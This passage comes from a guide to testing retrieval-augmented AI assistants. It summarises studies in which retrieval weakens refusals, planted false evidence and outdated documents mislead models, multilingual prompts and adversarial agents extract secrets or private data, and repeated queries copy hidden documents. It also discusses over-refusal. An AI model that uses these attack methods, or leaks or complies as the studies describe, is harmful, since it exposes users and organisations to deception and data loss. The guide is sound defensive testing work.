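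Testers can check for that by giving the model the right passage. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) did this with five small models and 1,000 harmless questions from an existing benchmark. The models got about 4 to 10 per cent right without documents and 82 to 92 per cent right with a document that contained the answer. Accuracy was only 20 to 33 per cent when the context included distracting documents and limited useful evidence. The test can't show how much of that drop came from the distractions and how much from the missing evidence, but it does show that the models could use a good passage. If Larkfield's assistant did well with the right passage supplied and badly in normal use, its developers should look at the search and selection first.

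The answer needs a test of faithfulness, or grounding, which measures how far the retrieved text supports it. Testers split a long answer into separate claims and check each one. If the assistant writes that a warranty lasts two years, covers labour and includes free collection, but the retrieved text supports only the first two claims, the score is two out of three. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) treats very low relevance in the retrieved text as a sign of a problem with the search, and very low faithfulness as a sign of a problem with the answer.

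IMDA points out that a summary which copies its source word for word gets a perfect faithfulness score, so testers may want to measure length as well. Test cases should also include imperfect sources. When the testing company Resaro examined an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts, 100 of its 400 test cases had realistic faults such as missing values and inconsistent numbers. An assistant that summarises tidy records correctly might still struggle with Larkfield's support tickets.

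Diagnosis is harder when an agent searches several times. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) explains that an early search result can change the questions the agent asks later, so one bad result can change the rest of the task. Rerunning only the last search would not show where the failure began. To evaluate a diagnostic method, the study introduces a known fault at a known step, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the method can trace the failure back to that fault.

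### Outdated and conflicting documents

An answer can accurately reflect a genuine company document and still be wrong because the document is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform policies. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly on its own and then got wrong after receiving an outdated document.

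A single outdated document often led models to abandon correct answers. GPT-5.5 did so in 74 of 83 medical cases. In the main comparison of open models, a Llama model abandoned 30 per cent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 per cent, even without an instruction to trust the document. Telling the models to follow the document raised those figures to 66 and 75 per cent.

That instruction is common. When a model's answers are poorly grounded, IMDA suggests telling it to rely only on the information provided. Larkfield's developers could follow this advice, see the faithfulness score rise, and make the assistant more likely to repeat an expired warranty policy. They would notice the problem only if they also measured accuracy against the current policy.

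Dates alone did little to help. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document but dated the question either before or after the guidance changed, the models' answers changed only slightly. When the text gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Marking an old policy "replaced on 1 March" may therefore work better than relying on the date at the top. The researchers also found that a search favouring recent documents reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were reliable.

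These experiments supplied a single outdated document, but a real search might return the old and new policies together, so testers should try both cases. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, 20 questions have sources that contradict each other, and the system must still give a complete and correct answer. Larkfield could build similar questions from policies it has replaced, since it already knows which version is right.

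### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Some questions have nothing to do with the product, such as when someone asks a printer company's assistant for political opinions. Others seem like ones the documents should cover but aren't answered there. For example, an employee might ask about the warranty on a printer that Larkfield has never sold. The search will probably return something, because it looks for the closest match, and the model may confidently answer with the policy for a similar printer.

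KnowOrNot, a Singapore government tool, tests for this by building questions from a set of documents and then removing the relevant information piece by piece. According to IMDA, the test checks whether the model still answers after the information it needs is gone. Sun and colleagues also include 20 questions whose answers are not in their collection.

Testers need ordinary, answerable questions in the same set, because otherwise an assistant that declines everything would pass. Retrieval can itself cause false refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline harmless questions because the retrieved documents contain harmful text. At Larkfield, a question about storing spare batteries might bring up a safety sheet about fires, and the assistant might treat the question as dangerous.

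### Planted false information

An attacker can also put false information where a system will retrieve it. Unlike a planted instruction, this text only has to look like evidence. Larkfield's brochure could contain an invented test result that makes the supplier's toner look better than its competitors'.

To test for this, OWASP AI Exchange recommends adding or editing documents through access an attacker would realistically have, such as a wiki or ticket comments, and measuring whether the search results and answers change. Testers should also check whether a false author or date leads the system to give a document extra trust. They should report any source they did not test.

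Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models with web search on 44 ordinary questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They ran each question with clean search results and with six kinds of manipulated results. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's chosen product or service. Success rates ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged 13.4 per cent. The experiment guaranteed that the planted pages appeared in the results, so these rates do not reflect how hard it is to get such a page into real search results.

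False evidence was more effective than hidden instructions. On Gemini 3 Flash, false claims hidden in a page succeeded in 18.2 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for instructions hidden in the same way. A filter that looks for instructions would be unlikely to detect the false claims. Success on the same model rose from 39 to 77 per cent as the number of apparently independent sources increased from one to three, but repeating a single source made almost no difference. A test with one false document could therefore make a product look safer than it is.

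Counting only complete successes also understates the attacks' effect. In the attack type that succeeded most often on average, 15 per cent of the failed attempts still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. Chen and colleagues tried adding a prompt that warned three models to examine their sources. This reduced the success rate on all three, but some attacks still succeeded on each.

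The most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made errors in a small additional test with genuine search results. In 8 of 10 cases, it denied that OpenClaw (a real agent program) or an add-on for it was legitimate. A test that contained only attacks would have missed these errors and given Claude a perfect score. GPT-5.4-mini answered the same questions correctly, but it recommended a made-up add-on in all 10 cases when the results contained false sources.

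### How retrieval can weaken refusals

An, Zhang and Dredze's *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) provided the first substantial evidence that even harmless, accurate documents can make a model less safe. The researchers gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automated judge rated the answers.

Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, had refused almost everything without retrieval, but its share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent with it. The model gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model, giving very few unsafe answers in any setting.

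Llama-3-8B gave 81.8 per cent of its unsafe answers when none of the documents retrieved from Wikipedia contained a harmful answer, so Wikipedia does not appear to have supplied most of them. These harmless sets accounted for so many unsafe answers because they made up 94.7 per cent of all retrieved sets. The model answered unsafely 7.9 per cent of the time with harmless sets, and 31.5 per cent of the time when at least one document contained a harmful answer. Some harmful sets may have been counted as harmless, because two automated judges had to agree before a document counted as unsafe.

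An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents. In some, the model had put the information to a different use, for example by turning an explanation of how to counter a false claim into an argument for that claim. In others, it had added harmful details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources. A relevant document may also make the topic appear acceptable, and the model then tries to be as helpful as it can. The experiment did not test these hypotheses directly, but it did show that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents tended to make it worse.

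A model can also appear safe because it is bad at using documents. Gemma-7B, for example, seemed largely unaffected by retrieval, but it also refused 22.2 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often concluding wrongly that they contained nothing relevant. Testers can catch this by running harmless questions alongside the harmful ones.

The researchers then tried two automated red-teaming methods that search for wording to get past a model's refusals. Wording that worked on models without documents mostly failed once the same models had them. Wording developed with documents in place worked more often, but it changed which documents the search returned, and its success rate fell when the model received the new ones. A team that ran only attacks developed without documents could conclude that its product was robust, even though direct questions were getting more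 unsafe answers than they did without documents.

The size of the effect depends on what counts as unsafe. The categories included unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice, which a law firm's assistant might be meant to help with. The study also used one keyword-based search method and one collection, so Larkfield could not use 9.2 per cent as an estimate for its own product.

### What RAG-Safety-Bench confirms and corrects

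An and colleagues let a search engine choose the documents, which made it difficult to separate the effects of a harmful answer, a related topic and a longer prompt. *RAG-Safety-Bench*, published in September 2026, separates these effects by supplying the documents directly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser put 346 harmful questions to five open models (which anyone can download) under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on a related topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

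The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Correct answers are not always harmful, so the researchers also had three automated judges rate harm, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two judged it unsafe. The judges often disagreed, but every model was most harmful when the documents included the answer and safest when the documents were random.

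With related documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi became slightly more harmful, from a low base, and Qwen became clearly more harmful. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information, then supplied harmful details anyway. Its share of correct answers hardly changed, presumably because much of what it added did not match the reference answer, so a test that scored only correctness would have missed the increase in harm.

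These results confirm that tests of a model without retrieval don't reliably predict how safe it will be with retrieval. They also partly support An and colleagues' finding that the models that are safest without retrieval tend to remain the safest with it. Phi and Llama did, but Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with either the answer or related documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* found a clear effect from harmless documents in only one of five models, so the effect appears less general than it did in the earlier study. This suggests that removing harmful answers from a collection would achieve more than the earlier study implied, though it would still not be enough for a model like Qwen. The safe results with random documents are also evidence against the idea that a long prompt alone is enough to weaken refusals. However, the two studies used different models and chose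 documents differently, so neither result refutes the other.

In many of the refusals with random documents, the model explained that the documents did not cover the subject, rather than declining because the request was dangerous. This protection may disappear as soon as the search finds a better document, so the results are less reassuring than they look. Testers should record the reason for each refusal.

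All five models were small and open. The researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They also ran the benchmark only once and tested the models without the filters and safety instructions that a finished product might have.

### Evidence from larger and commercial models

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested open and commercial models with real web pages. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, eight open models averaged 1.80 without retrieval and 2.66 when they fetched a relevant page. With irrelevant pages the average was 1.72, which fits the result for random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25.

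The choice of models partly explains why that last figure seems to contradict the mixed results for related documents. Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen, the outlier in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Pages with warnings raised the Qwen models' scores by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Other models therefore show the effect too, but the average over all eight overstates its strength for them.

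The warning pages raised harm in all six commercial or larger models, though usually by much less. Harm rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The first three had refused nearly every request without retrieval and still refused most requests with it.

Most of the open models were less harmful when they had fetched the page in an earlier, innocent turn than when they fetched it in response to the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Pasting documents into the prompt could therefore produce a different result, so testers should deliver them the way the product does.

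Documents that directly help with a harmful request are a harder test. In a later experiment, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave ten models harmful requests with links to such pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3 per cent of the English requests, and 44.4 per cent of its answers after doing so were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched the page for 39.5 per cent, and 73.5 per cent of its answers after doing so were harmful. Claude therefore gave harmful answers after retrieval to roughly 9 per cent of all the English requests, and Gemini to roughly 29 per cent. The study had no comparison without documents, so it cannot show how much of the harm retrieval added.

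Across the ten models, an average of 46.9 per cent of harmful requests in English led to a page being fetched, compared with 67.4 per cent in six other languages. Four small models seemed safer in some languages, often because they could not do the task. When these models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40 per cent of the harmless answers that the researchers audited were genuine refusals. A company whose staff write in several languages needs to test in each language and check whether harmless answers are refusals.

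Evidence on more recent leading models is less direct. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average failure rate without tools, but it failed to refuse 18.1 per cent of harmful requests with tools, up from 13.6 per cent without them. Those tests involved images and tools rather than searches of a document collection, so retrieval could plausibly have a similar effect, but the tests did not measure it. Developers have since released newer models than those named here, and a company using one would have to run its own comparison with and without documents.

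## Testing for oversharing

Larkfield's testers need separate tests for oversharing because even an accurate answer can disclose too much. They also need to identify the cause of each leak, because a wrong folder setting and a careless sentence can produce the same leak but need different fixes.

### Four ways to overshare

| Failure | Example at Larkfield | What probably has to change |
|---|---|---|
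| The system reads a file that the user may not see | The search ignores folder permissions, and a technician's question brings up the payroll file | The access check in the search component |
| The user has permission that nobody intended | A manager saved the redundancy plan in a folder that all staff can open | The permissions on the folder |
| The answer includes private detail that the task does not need | Asked who can cover Monday's repairs, the assistant adds that one technician is in hospital | What the assistant retrieves, and how it writes its answers |
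| Information passes to the wrong recipient | A reply to one customer mentions another customer's unpaid bills | The checks on outgoing text, and the separation between one user's data and another's |

Reading a forbidden file breaks an access rule. In the other three cases, the assistant can overshare even when every access rule works as configured.

A single answer can involve more than one of these failures. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Somebody had left the file where she could open it, and Copilot used it for a task that didn't require it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the leak.

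### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why access rules are not enough. In this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits its setting. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about an illness, which is a proper flow. If the doctor passed the same facts to the patient's employer, the flow would usually be improper, although the facts would be just as secret as before. Whether a flow is proper depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared.

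A permission check determines only whether a particular user may open a particular file. It runs before the model has written anything, so it can't take account of which sentence from the file will appear in the answer or where the answer will go next. Suppose a Larkfield personnel officer asks the assistant to draft next week's rota for the whole depot. She is allowed to open a technician's medical note because she handles sick pay, so the check correctly lets the assistant read it. If the rota then gives the diagnosis as the reason for a gap on Tuesday, the assistant has overshared. Removing her access to the note would be the wrong fix, since she needs it for other work.

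IMDA makes a similar point without using the theory. A bank's chatbot may give a customer service representative a customer's account number, because that is part of its task, but not the customer's home address if the address is unrelated to that task. Microsoft's slides on governing Copilot also list access to information "beyond what the user needs for their role" as a separate risk from unauthorised disclosure.

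The theory doesn't settle hard cases in practice. A depot manager might think the reason for an absence is necessary for planning, and the absent technician might disagree. Gomaa and colleagues note that norms about sharing also vary between cultures and legal systems. A tester should not leave such questions to whoever scores the answers. For each test case, the company can write down who is asking, what the task is, who will receive the result and which facts the result may contain. People may still argue about the rule, but they can then agree on whether the assistant broke it.

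### What permissions do and do not cover in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft says Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". If this rule works, Copilot never reads a file for a user who isn't allowed to view it, but it can still expose files that the user was given permission to view by mistake.

Such mistakes are easy to make. In 2024 guidance on SharePoint files, Microsoft says people often save important files without checking who can open the folder. Some also share with a large group because it's easier than choosing individuals. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists public links, excessive group access and broken inheritance as causes of oversharing. Inheritance is broken when a file or folder no longer follows the permissions of the site above it.

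Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot may appear to users to expose content that somebody had already overshared. That is a fair account of the cause, but Copilot also makes such content easier to find. Before Copilot, an employee had to know that a redundancy plan existed, or come across it by chance. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious staff, but agents do not get tired or frustrated. He also said that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. He gave no count, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so his statement is weak evidence of how common the problem is. His explanation is convincing even without a count.

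Microsoft mostly advises organisations to clean up their sites and permissions. Its SharePoint guidance recommends that administrators run reports on recent sharing with the whole company, restrict or delete inactive sites, and limit the most sensitive sites to a named group. The reports covered 28 days, so they could miss a folder opened to all staff years ago. Microsoft's newer slides set out a sensible order for the work: find the high-risk sites, apply temporary protections to Copilot, and then correct the permissions. The temporary protections matter because an organisation with thousands of sites can't review every site in a week.

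Clean-up and testing find different things. An administrator's report can list a folder that is open to everyone without showing whether it contains anything sensitive. A tester who signs in as an ordinary technician and asks the AI system about pay, redundancies or disciplinary cases can see what a curious technician would find. The test account needs the permissions that a real technician has accumulated over the years. A new account without those permissions could pass every test even if other staff at the depot can read the payroll.

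### The February 2026 error

Companies can also keep some material out of Copilot's answers even when the user has permission to open it. They label an email or file, for example as Confidential, and set a data loss prevention policy that excludes anything with that label. Microsoft says Copilot can still offer a link to content whose label prevents summarising, which the user opens outside Copilot.

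In early 2026 this safeguard failed for some emails. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January. On 3 February, Microsoft said in an advisory that a "code issue" had let Copilot Chat use labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

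John reports that the emails were in users' own folders, so the error, as Microsoft described it, did not open anyone else's mailbox. Unlike EchoLeak, it involved no attacker. The permission check worked, but the additional safeguard failed. Companies set such a policy because permission is not their only concern. An employee who asks for a summary of the week's correspondence may paste it into a report for a wider audience, and the summary could include a confidential figure.

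The writer at Office365ITPros also sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny" with the Confidential label, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This is close to a good leak test, because the project did not exist and any detail in the answer could only have come from the email. But the fix had already arrived, so the test confirmed the repair and not the original error. The reply also revealed that a confidential email on the subject existed, which could matter if an employee asked about a company that Larkfield was secretly planning to buy.

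Office365ITPros points out that confidential emails ordinarily end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could have caught the error with a simple test. Larkfield could do the same by placing a labelled message in every folder and asking about each one. The writer could not tell whether the error had always been there or came with a software change, and Larkfield would have no better way of knowing, so it would have to repeat the test after updates.

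### Designing a leak test

Public benchmarks are of limited use here because none contains Larkfield's tickets or its rules about who may see them. IMDA recommends that organisations build their own tests, starting with a list of what counts as sensitive. It divides sensitive data into information connected with the product's work (such as customers' addresses, medical details and contracts) and technical information (such as passwords, access keys and the system prompt).

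A canary is made-up, recognisable data that testers place in a system to see whether it leaks. Larkfield might create a fictitious customer with an unused telephone number, in a ticket that technicians may not read. If the number appears in a technician's answer, testers will know it came from that ticket, and no real customer's data will have been exposed. Using a different number in each restricted place would also make a leak easier to trace. IMDA warns that canaries can affect a product's performance or behaviour and advises using them sparingly. Larkfield's staff might also mistake the fictitious customer for a real one and try to call them.

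Most requests should be targeted, meaning that they ask for a particular item the system holds. An untargeted request asks for a type of sensitive data without naming a person or record. IMDA suggests including a few of these, partly to see whether the product makes things up. If a tester asks for any credit card number and the model invents one, the answer is troubling, but no customer's data has leaked. With a targeted request for a canary, testers can tell a leaked value from an invented one because they know the correct value.

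To test the access check, IMDA suggests marking a few records in the knowledge base as confidential and seeing whether anyone can get the product to quote from them. This works only if the mark is connected to an access rule. If a document has "confidential" typed at the top but no restriction on it, the test measures only whether the model responds to the word.

A test for unnecessary detail can use an innocent request. IMDA suggests adding sensitive details to a customer's record, asking a general question about the customer that doesn't require them, and checking whether the answer includes them. At Larkfield, the invented customer's record could mention a recent operation. A technician then asks when to visit. A good answer gives the time and perhaps says to ring first. An answer that mentions the operation fails the test, even though nobody attacked the system and the technician was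 allowed to read the whole record.

To check whether the assistant shares information with the wrong recipients, testers need to read the drafts and ticket comments it produces, as well as its chat replies, and compare them with what each recipient is allowed to know. IMDA also notes that products may store or cache data, and recommends checking that sessions are isolated. If they aren't, the assistant could show one employee part of another's conversation.

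The scoring method depends on what information the testers planted. A simple rule can find a telephone number by its format or its exact digits. But a rule that searches for the word "operation" would miss an answer that instead says the customer will be on crutches until June. For cases like that, IMDA recommends having a language model or a person judge the answer.

### What the figures tell the owner

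Suppose Larkfield's testers send 200 forbidden requests and 100 legitimate ones. Six of the forbidden requests lead to disclosures. In another 20, the assistant tries to comply but fails to provide the protected data. It refuses 15 of the legitimate requests.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate | 6 of 200 forbidden requests | 3% |
| Attempted compliance, including successes | 26 of 200 forbidden requests | 13% |
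| False refusal rate | 15 of 100 legitimate requests | 15% |

The disclosure rate measures how often protected information came out in the test. Like any failure rate from adversarial testing, it is not an estimate for everyday use. It also gives every disclosure the same weight, so the owner should read all six answers. Six internal telephone extensions would be a nuisance, but six medical notes could be a reason to delay the launch. The rate is also uncertain. Even if the 200 requests were a random sample of all similar requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent.

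Attempted compliance measures how often the assistant tried to help with a forbidden request. IMDA calls this the compliance rate and treats a high figure as a warning even when the attempts fail. The owner also needs to know why the 20 attempts failed. A safeguard worked if the access check withheld the file each time, but Larkfield was lucky if the search missed the file or the model made up a wrong address. In that case, a better search engine could turn those failures into disclosures and raise the disclosure rate to as much as 13 per cent, even if the model tried to comply no more often. A team that looked only at the current rate of 3 per cent would miss this risk.

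The false refusal rate measures how often the assistant refuses legitimate requests from staff. The 100 legitimate requests should include some that can only be met by sharing sensitive information, such as a technician asking for the address of the next repair. If the assistant refuses 15 per cent of requests like that, technicians will find another way to get the address, which may protect it less well. The rate also shows whether the assistant discloses little only because it refuses most requests.

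Larkfield can use the same 300 requests to find out whether a particular safeguard, such as the system prompt, is helping. IMDA suggests running the tests with and without the system prompt. If disclosures fall only slightly with the prompt in place, the prompt may need to name more kinds of data or give examples. If disclosures rise, the developers should rewrite it. If legitimate requests start to fail, its wording is too broad. IMDA also cites advice from security organisations not to rely on a system prompt as a critical control. An instruction not to reveal salaries can reduce disclosures, but the model can't reveal salaries from the payroll file if it never receives that file.

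### Safeguards that work in one language and fail in another

The disclosure rate can also hide large differences between groups of requests. One example comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that use AI with specialist testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes an unnamed manufacturer whose staff used a chatbot to look up product specifications and solve technical problems in English and Chinese. The testers, from a security product called Vulcan, ran over 800 test cases in each language, with about 40 for each threat. The threats included leaks of confidential business data and of the chatbot's own instructions.

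Attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks in English. In one published example, the chatbot refused an employee's English request for sales commission rates and referred the employee to a manual. When it received the same request in Chinese, it produced a list of rates and asked the employee to keep them confidential.

The manufacturer had built the chatbot on Mistral-7B, a small open model, added Chinese vocabulary and trained it further to hold good conversations in both languages. The training evidently improved the chatbot's fluency in Chinese more than its refusals. AI Verify Foundation recommends aligning safeguards across languages, masking highly confidential information before indexing it, and checking permissions for each document. Masking and permission checks don't depend on the language of the question.

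AI Verify Foundation does not publish the success rates, so "nearly double" could mean 4 per cent against 2 or 80 per cent against 40. A language model scored the security tests and failed any answer that went along with the harmful aim of the request, so a list of invented commission rates would fail just as a list of real ones would. AI Verify Foundation treats the published example as confidential information but reports no comparison with the manufacturer's real rates. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the chatbot complied more often in Chinese, but weaker evidence of how much real data it disclosed, which canaries would have shown.

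The testers also sent requests so quickly that the manufacturer's defences misclassified them as an attack and temporarily shut down the connection. AI Verify Foundation suggests slowing the tests down or configuring the defences to allow for them.

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) adds evidence from more languages. It describes a contest in January 2026 in which more than 80 specialists from 14 countries tried to extract planted secrets from seven simulated applications. Each participant worked in English and in a language of their own country. Each also had a different secret to find, so nobody could score points by copying a colleague's answer. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

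| What the attempt exploited | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in how well the application understood intent across languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| The way the application processed unusual forms of text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Politeness, authority or cultural norms | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| A misleading context for the request | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The applications did worse in the regional languages in three of the four categories, though in one of those by only a percentage point. The exception was appeals to politeness or authority, which worked better in English. The clearest weakness was in handling unusual text, where attempts succeeded more than twice as often as in English. IMDA writes that the English applications effectively identified the intent behind requests, even though nearly half of the English attempts in that category succeeded.

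These rates can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary product would leak data. The organisers built the applications for participants to break, ran them on two fairly small open models, and gave participants hands-on training beforehand. Participants also faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other.

Vietnamese participants in the contest solved the easy challenges within half an hour, but their approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A company therefore can't test one language besides English and assume that the rest will behave the same way. IMDA also found that the same request could leak the secret one time and not another, which is a reason to repeat each case.

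Test results depend heavily on what the judge counts as a leak. In one example, an application declined to reveal the secret word "sunflower", but offered hints about gardening, growth and beauty. IMDA recorded no leak, which is correct if only the word itself counts. IMDA's testing guidance suggests a scale with a separate level for indirect help. On that scale, the result would have shown that the application gave away a good part of the answer.

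### Telling an outsider more than the task requires

Leak tests usually check whether a user can obtain forbidden information, but an assistant that deals with outsiders can also reveal its own user's private information to them. Gomaa and colleagues built the ConVerse benchmark to measure this second kind of leak. In each test, an assistant plans a trip, buys a home or arranges insurance for one of 12 fictional users, with access to that user's emails, bank records and medical history. It negotiates with a second AI agent that represents a company selling the service. Over several messages, that agent asks for private details and gives plausible reasons for needing them.

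ConVerse has 864 attacks. Of these, 611 seek private information, and the other 253 try to make the assistant do something the user would not want, such as cancel an appointment. The researchers sorted the private information by its connection to the task:

- Unrelated information, such as a relative's employer when the user is planning a holiday, should stay private.
- Related but private information, such as the dates of past trips, may look relevant, but the company does not need it.
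- Related and useful information is necessary for the task, but only in a less detailed form.

The useful information is the hardest to handle. A home buyer in the benchmark has parents-in-law who visit every month from Vancouver. An estate agent needs to know that the family wants room for guests, but not who the guests are, how often they come or where they live. A yes-or-no access rule would either withhold a fact that would help find the right house or release the whole email. The assistant has to read the email and use judgement to write something vaguer.

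In the travel tasks, success rates for the privacy attacks ranged from about 28 to 88 per cent.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

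Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but their results only partly support this. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked relatively little, but it also left about a third of the plan unfinished, and an assistant that does less has fewer chances to reveal anything. Still, a model does not seem to have to leak more to be more useful. Grok 3 completed slightly more of the plan than GPT-5, made better-rated choices, and leaked about 20 percentage points less. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more than o3-mini and leaked about half as often.

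Leaks were most common where the information seemed to belong in the conversation. In the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away too much detail in 91 to 94 per cent of attacks seeking information useful to the task, compared with 58 to 72 per cent of those seeking unrelated information. It revealed health data in 96 per cent of the relevant attacks when arranging insurance and in 50 per cent when buying a home, though the second figure is based on few cases. Testing only with requests for obviously irrelevant secrets would therefore underestimate how often such an assistant overshares.

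An instruction to consider whether each detail was necessary helped, but not enough. It reduced the success rate from 67 to 44 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 28 to 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The measurements look sound. GPT-5 was the judge, but it mainly had to match the assistant's messages against private passages that the researchers had already identified. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged instead, GPT-5's own rate fell from 88.5 to 81.6 per cent, and most of the other models' rates barely changed. One of the researchers checked 80 of the privacy verdicts by hand and found no errors. The benchmark cannot estimate everyday risk, because the users and their data are fictional, the company's agent is hostile in every case, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Larkfield could still use the design. Its assistant drafts emails to suppliers and customers, so a tester could check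 whether a request for a quotation mentions only the number of printers or also the reason Larkfield urgently needs them.

### Copying the documents behind a system

Disclosure can also happen in bulk, when a user asks a long series of questions to try to reconstruct the documents the system draws on. This matters most when users are allowed to question the system but not to see the documents, as with a public chatbot built on a company's private manuals. It matters less for files that every Larkfield employee can already open.

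*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks on 14 models, using four document collections and 200 queries per attack. It measured how many different passages leaked, as a share of the most that 200 queries could have retrieved. A score of 88 per cent therefore means 88 per cent of that maximum, not of the whole collection.

Results varied widely with the combination of attack and model. On a collection of company emails, one attack scored 88.3 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8 per cent against DeepSeek-V3. A different attack scored 64.4 per cent against DeepSeek-V3, so a team that tried only the first might have mistaken that model for the safe choice. Results also depended on the collection, because some collections made it easier for an attacker to keep finding new passages.

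Zhang and colleagues also found that models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. The correlation was moderate, at 0.58, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Systems that were more faithful to their documents were also more likely to reproduce them for an attacker. Summarising the passages before the model saw them cut leakage considerably but made the answers less faithful. Developers who improve faithfulness to fix wrong answers should therefore rerun their leak tests.

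*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares four defences that work at different stages. One rejects suspicious questions before the search. Another discards passages that are not similar enough to the question. The other two act on the answer, by instructing the model to withhold private material or to summarise instead of quoting. Each defence reduced some attacks, but none stopped them all. The filter on questions did well against open requests to copy text, but failed against an attack that used ordinary-looking questions, because no single question revealed the purpose. Similarly, a filter tested by Zhang and colleagues reduced most of the published attacks to below 1 per cent, but disguised requests still reached almost 60 per cent.

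The choice of measure also affects these results. Qi and colleagues scored both copied wording and similarity of meaning, because a model can reveal a patient's history without repeating a sentence of it. Larkfield's testers would miss such a leak if they searched the answers only for exact text.

The similarity requirement gave the strongest protection overall. When Qi and colleagues raised it far enough, extraction fell close to zero for nearly every attack, but the search also missed more of the passages it should have found. Larkfield could make its repair manuals almost impossible to copy this way, but it would have to rerun its legitimate requests to check whether technicians could still get an answer from them.

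## Testing integrations and the actions taken through them

Larkfield's assistant can write Priya a good reply and still change the wrong customer's ticket, and nobody who reads only the reply would notice. When an assistant can act, testers have to check each step between the request and the action, then look in the ticket system to see what changed.

### The checks in one tool call

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to tell Mr Okafor, through his ticket, that his printer will arrive on Thursday. The model produces a tool call, and the application runs it and returns the result as text.

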